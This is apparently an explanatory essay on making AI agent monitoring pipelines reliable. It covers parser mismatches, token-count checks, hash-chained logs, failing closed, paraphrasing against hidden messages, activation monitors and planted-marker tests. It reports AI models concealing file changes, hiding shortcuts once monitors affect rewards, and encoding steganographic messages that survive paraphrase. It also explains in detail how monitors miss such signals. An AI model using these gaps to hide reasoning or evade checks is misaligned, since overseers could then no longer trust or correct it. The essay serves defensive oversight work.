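If the monitor and the tool executor parse the same output separately, they can extract different tool calls. vLLM's current design uses one parser for each request, and the monitor and executor can both use its result. The monitor should approve a specific parsed object, and the executor should run only that object. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the object's contents, lets the executor check that the object hasn't changed since the monitor approved it.

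vLLM's code contains an example of what can go wrong. Older versions of OpenAI's harmony library could leave a control marker attached to the name of a tool. vLLM removes it before using the name. A monitor that parsed the output with the old library and lacked this correction would read a different name from the one the executor used, so a rule for that tool might not apply.

The Android flaw and the history of intrusion detection strongly support this measure, although neither involved language models. It slows the tool somewhat, because the tool has to wait for the monitor. A single parser fault also affects both programs. If the parser drops a call, the tool won't run, but the monitor won't receive any record of the attempt either. The monitor should therefore also receive any text that the parser could not place in a field.

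### When parsing fails

Parsers differ in how they handle output they cannot parse. When vLLM's general parser hits an error while extracting a tool call from a complete reply, it records the failure in its usage statistics and passes the error on. vLLM also checks at startup that the tokenizer has everything the chosen parser needs, and does not start if anything is missing.

vLLM's gpt-oss parser is more tolerant. If the output ends at a point where the parser cannot finish normally, it logs a warning and returns the text of the unfinished message as an answer. Hugging Face's helper function also falls back to plain text, and its documentation mentions no warning.

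The text that the gpt-oss parser's warning calls "recovered raw output" may be incomplete. If the parser rejects a token, it skips that token without a warning and leaves it out of the recovered text. An investigator would need the original token ids to find out what the parser skipped.

When a tool call fails to parse, returning an error is safer for the tool executor, which then has nothing to run. The raw text is more useful to a monitor, provided it is flagged as a parsing failure. A developer can send the error to the executor and the flagged text to the monitor. This interrupts more sessions, including some in which a tolerant parser would have correctly recovered a harmless call.

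### Checking that nothing is missing

Token counts can reveal some losses that a reader would not notice. For a complete output,

tokens in reasoning + tokens in answers + tokens in tool calls + structural tokens = tokens generated

If the fields together contain fewer tokens than the model generated, some text is missing from every field. If they contain more, the software has counted something twice. The serving software has to count the generated tokens before parsing. Some models mark field boundaries with ordinary text, so a single token can contain the end of one field and the start of the next. The check needs a rule for counting these shared tokens.

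vLLM already has a function that counts reasoning tokens. A positive count next to an empty reasoning field would be a clear warning, but the function relies on the configured reasoning parser, so one mistake could corrupt both the count and the field.

Sequence numbers detect missing messages. If a log contains messages 1, 2 and 4, message 3 is missing. Losing the last message leaves no gap, so the server also has to send the total when the session ends.

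The stop reason shows whether the model reached a length limit, but it can be wrong, as it was in the case reported by the developer ToastyTheBot. ToastyTheBot proposed checking for replies that contain reasoning but no answer or tool call, which would catch the error without relying on the stop reason. These checks take little computing, but someone has to investigate the alarms.

Security engineers recognised this kind of failure long before language models. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, has separate entries for truncating and omitting security information. Its *CWE-222* (2006) covers truncation that "can obscure the source or nature of an attack". CVE Find's *CWE-223 Detail* (2006) reproduces the entry on omission, which includes failing to record information needed to decide whether an action is safe. A monitor that never receives the end of an agent's reasoning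 could fit either description.

### Logs that reveal tampering

An agent that can edit its own log can remove evidence after the monitor's software has recorded it. METR argues that, as AIs start covering up evidence of misbehaviour, developers should treat observability tools as security-critical infrastructure. The concern is realistic, since Claude Mythos Preview tried to keep its file changes out of a project's history.

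A hash chain makes later changes detectable. The software calculates a hash for each record from the record itself and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the nth record, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two inputs. If someone alters record 7, its hash changes, and every later hash stops matching. Each record needs only about 32 extra bytes.

Someone who controls the whole log could alter an entry and recalculate every hash from that point on. The software therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to a machine that the agent cannot reach. Even then, the hash chain protects only what entered the log. If a parser dropped a tool call before the transcript was logged, the chain would preserve the incomplete transcript.

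### Failing closed

A system fails closed if it blocks an action or asks for review when a check doesn't work, and fails open if it lets the action through. GajShield's *Attackers steal METR API key and consume AI credits worth about 600000* describes a case of failing open. In March 2026, attackers found a dashboard for running agents on a METR researcher's personal cloud server. The dashboard was supposed to require a Google login, but a fault had silently disabled this check. A monitor that treats an error as approval has the same weakness, although this incident involved access control rather than an output monitor.

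Anthropic's auto mode did the opposite and blocked commands while its classifier was out of service.

Failing closed can be impractical if errors are common. One judge in the experiment by Weng and colleagues returned unreadable verdicts 21% of the time, and blocking an action after each one would make the agent almost unusable. One retry would reduce the rate to about 4% if the errors were independent, but a judge that fails on a transcript once may well fail on it again. It makes sense to retry once or twice, then try a different judge, and then ask a person. An operator might reasonably accept the risk of allowing actions that cannot change anything, such as looking up the weather, without a readable verdict.

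### Paraphrasing as a defence against hidden messages

The measures so far all deal with how software handles text, so a message hidden in the choice of words would survive them. To try to destroy such a message, another model can paraphrase the output before the recipient reads it. Paraphrasing only the monitor's copy would not stop the message, because the recipient would still get the original.

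Anwar and colleagues tested this on summaries of loan applications. They trained a model to hide each applicant's nationality in a summary, then to accept or reject the applicant from the summary alone. The correct decision depended on nationality, so a reader who missed the hidden signal could be right only about 70% of the time. The researchers tried six ways of hiding it, with 1,000 summaries for each. Before paraphrasing, the model was always right. The table gives its accuracy afterwards:

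| Where the signal was | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting, two versions | 100% and 96% | 61% and 74% |
| Wording, two versions | 84% and 50% | 38% and 52% |
| Meaning, two versions | 100% and 100% | 95% and 100% |

The mild paraphraser removed only one of the six signals. The aggressive one disrupted formatting and wording much more but left signals in the meaning almost intact, as expected, since paraphrasers are supposed to preserve meaning.

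The aggressive paraphraser also damaged 12% to 24% of the summaries, depending on the hiding method, according to a model that compared them with the originals. In one case, it changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly ones. The researchers measured the effect of such errors on summaries that contained no hidden signal. After aggressive paraphrasing, a model's accuracy fell from 67% to 59% on applications it should have rejected and rose slightly on those it should have accepted. The rewriting had removed some unfavourable details. A safety judge that read such a paraphrase might likewise miss signs of misconduct.

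These results also limit what paraphrasing can reveal in an audit. To look for codes in the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on paraphrases, then compared their performance. Anwar and colleagues point out that similar performance could mean there was no code or that the code had survived. If the copy trained on paraphrases did worse, the paraphrasing could have removed either a code or ordinary information. Anwar and colleagues planted the signals in their own experiments and used only one kind of document, so signals that a model develops by itself might be easier to remove.

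Paraphrasing is considerably more effective at removing hidden messages when the paraphraser is told what to look for. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) had models encode short messages in the kind of reasoning they used at each step. On difficult science questions, the recipient still recovered 89% to 99% of the messages after ordinary paraphrasing. When they told the paraphraser which kind of reasoning to remove, recovery fell by 58 to 72 percentage points in the three models they tested. For two of the models, the recipient still recovered about 20% of the messages, compared with roughly 5% for random guessing at messages of that length.

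The targeted test covered only one kind of reasoning and one set of questions. A real defender would first have to find out which kind of reasoning carried the message. Removing all written reasoning was a poor alternative because it reduced accuracy on the science questions by 20 to 33 points.

A paraphraser can also be trained to make hidden content readable instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues trained one to reduce the steganographic gap between an agent that can read the code and a trusted agent that cannot. On a simple task with known code words, it nearly eliminated the gap, while the performance of the agent that could read the code stayed about the same. Giving the trusted agent more time to reason also helped, because it worked out the code more often. Both methods look promising, but the researchers knew that a code existed and had an agent that could read it.

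### Reading the network instead of the text

Monitors that read a model's activations can look for information the model never wrote down. They also avoid parser faults, but they can miss facts that are obvious in the transcript.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how much detail survives when a model translates an activation into English. A judge had to pick out the true account of a conversation from rivals with one or two false details. Denamganaï scored each judge by its gain over a judge that received evidence from the wrong conversation:

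gain = (score − score with the wrong evidence) / (perfect score − score with the wrong evidence)

A judge gained 12% for a Qwen model and about 25% for a Gemma model when it read the explanations, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the transcripts. The explanations usually conveyed the topic of a conversation but not enough detail to rule out a similar false account.

An explanation of a model's activation inevitably loses some information about facts that the conversation settles. The network calculates the activation from the conversation, and the explanation comes from the activation, so neither can contain more about those facts than the transcript does. The usual quality test, which checks whether a second model can reconstruct the activation from the explanation, doesn't measure this loss. Two models that shared a private meaning for certain words could pass the test while a human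 reader drew the wrong conclusion.

Activations are more useful for questions that can't be answered from the transcript. Denamganaï tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer. A simple classifier trained on the activations could detect this, but the English explanations never mentioned the hint. Narrow classifiers therefore seem a better addition to a text monitor than general explanations. But they need access to the network and training examples for each question, and Westphal and colleagues showed that further training can make such classifiers fail. Denamganaï studied two small models, so explanations of larger models might be better or worse.

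### Testing a monitor with planted markers

An operator can measure accidental loss without using harmful content. The operator asks the model to write a unique phrase in its reasoning, in its answer, in a tool argument, or just before it switches from reasoning to a tool call. The operator then searches for the phrase in the exact input that reaches the monitor.

Most tests should begin with live generation under normal load. Replaying saved token ids through a parser takes less compute and is easier to repeat, but it misses faults that occur during generation, such as a false end-of-output token.

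The study by Li, Zhang and Lv shows how easily a test for parser errors can start too late, after the parser has already run. To check whether a parser had lost the missing tool calls, they inspected the streamed events and found no tool-call events. But in vLLM the parser creates those events, so their absence could not rule out a parser error. The researchers' evidence from the token mask is more convincing.

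Rare faults require many tests. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects 0.25% of requests, an operator needs n tests such that

1 − 0.9975ⁿ ≥ 0.95

which gives about 1,200. Each position needs its own set, because a marker in the answer tells the operator nothing about losses at the end of the reasoning.

The operator can test the completeness checks by deleting known records from copies of real sessions, shortening some messages and swapping others, then counting the alarms. Some copies should remain intact to measure false alarms. Deleting the last record is a particularly important test, because a check that looks only for gaps will miss that deletion.

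The operator should report how often the monitor recognises misconduct separately from how many markers reach it. If 99% of markers reach the monitor and it flags 90% of test violations that arrive whole, improving the parser can raise the overall detection rate by at most one percentage point. If only 70% of markers arrive, the operator should fix the parser first.

Planted markers do not test deliberate concealment, because the model has no reason to hide a harmless phrase. They should also stay out of training data, or future models might learn to treat marked sessions differently.

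### Why a monitor should stay out of training

Lowering a model's reward in training whenever a monitor raises an alarm can teach the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts while still taking them, even if the monitor is a good one. Google's accidental run showed this effect.

The model that Skaf and colleagues trained learned to use substitute characters and synonyms under the same kind of pressure. A more sophisticated monitor would remove the easiest ways to evade it, but training would still reward any that remained.

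Paraphrasers have the same problem. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) warns that a model trained with a paraphraser might learn codes that survive paraphrasing. It suggests training with one paraphraser and deploying a very different one, in the hope that a code suited to the first would fail against the second. This might work against codes that depend on wording, but it would probably do less against signals in the meaning, which any accurate paraphraser preserves.

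Rewarding a model for correct formatting seems much safer than rewarding it for a clean verdict from the monitor. A developer can lower the reward for a malformed tool call without judging what the call or the reasoning contains. This gives the model a reason to write output that every parser can read. But the software that calculates the reward should receive only what it needs to check the format, because Anthropic's accidents show how easily reasoning can reach it unintentionally.

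To correct misconduct that a monitor finds, developers can still investigate its cause and change the task or the training data, while keeping at least one monitor that has no influence on rewards. They should also avoid repeatedly using that monitor to choose between versions of a model, because choosing the version with the fewest alarms can also favour concealment, though more slowly than using the monitor in rewards.

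### The weather request in a hardened pipeline

In the original example, a user asked about the weather in San Francisco, and the parsed message lacked the last sentence of the model's reasoning. A hardened pipeline could handle the same request as follows, with invented token counts:

1. The model reasons freely. When it opens a call to the weather function, a grammar restricts the arguments to valid JSON with a location.
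2. The serving software saves all 67 token ids, the software versions and the stop reason, which indicates a tool call. It numbers the record and adds it to the hash chain.
3. One parser reads the ids. It finds 40 tokens of reasoning, 9 of arguments and 18 of structure, which add up to 67.
4. The monitor receives the reasoning, the parsed call and any text that the parser could not place. It uses canonical copies for its fixed rules, and its judge reads the original with visible labels for control tokens.
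5. The monitor approves the hash of the parsed call. The executor checks that the hash matches and then runs the function.

If the parser lost the last sentence of the reasoning, the total might come to only 55. The software would hold the call, parse the saved ids again and alert an engineer if the result was the same. If a token limit cut the output off halfway through "San Francisco", the stop reason would indicate truncation, and the software would request the call again with a higher limit. An operator might let a weather lookup run despite a missing sentence, but the same fault before a command to delete a database should stop the agent.

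Even a record that passes every check can carry a hidden signal. If a model requesting the weather could write either "San Francisco" or "San Francisco, CA", its choice could mean yes or no to a recipient who knows the code. Both versions would be valid under the grammar, the token counts would be consistent, and the request would contain nothing for the monitor to flag.
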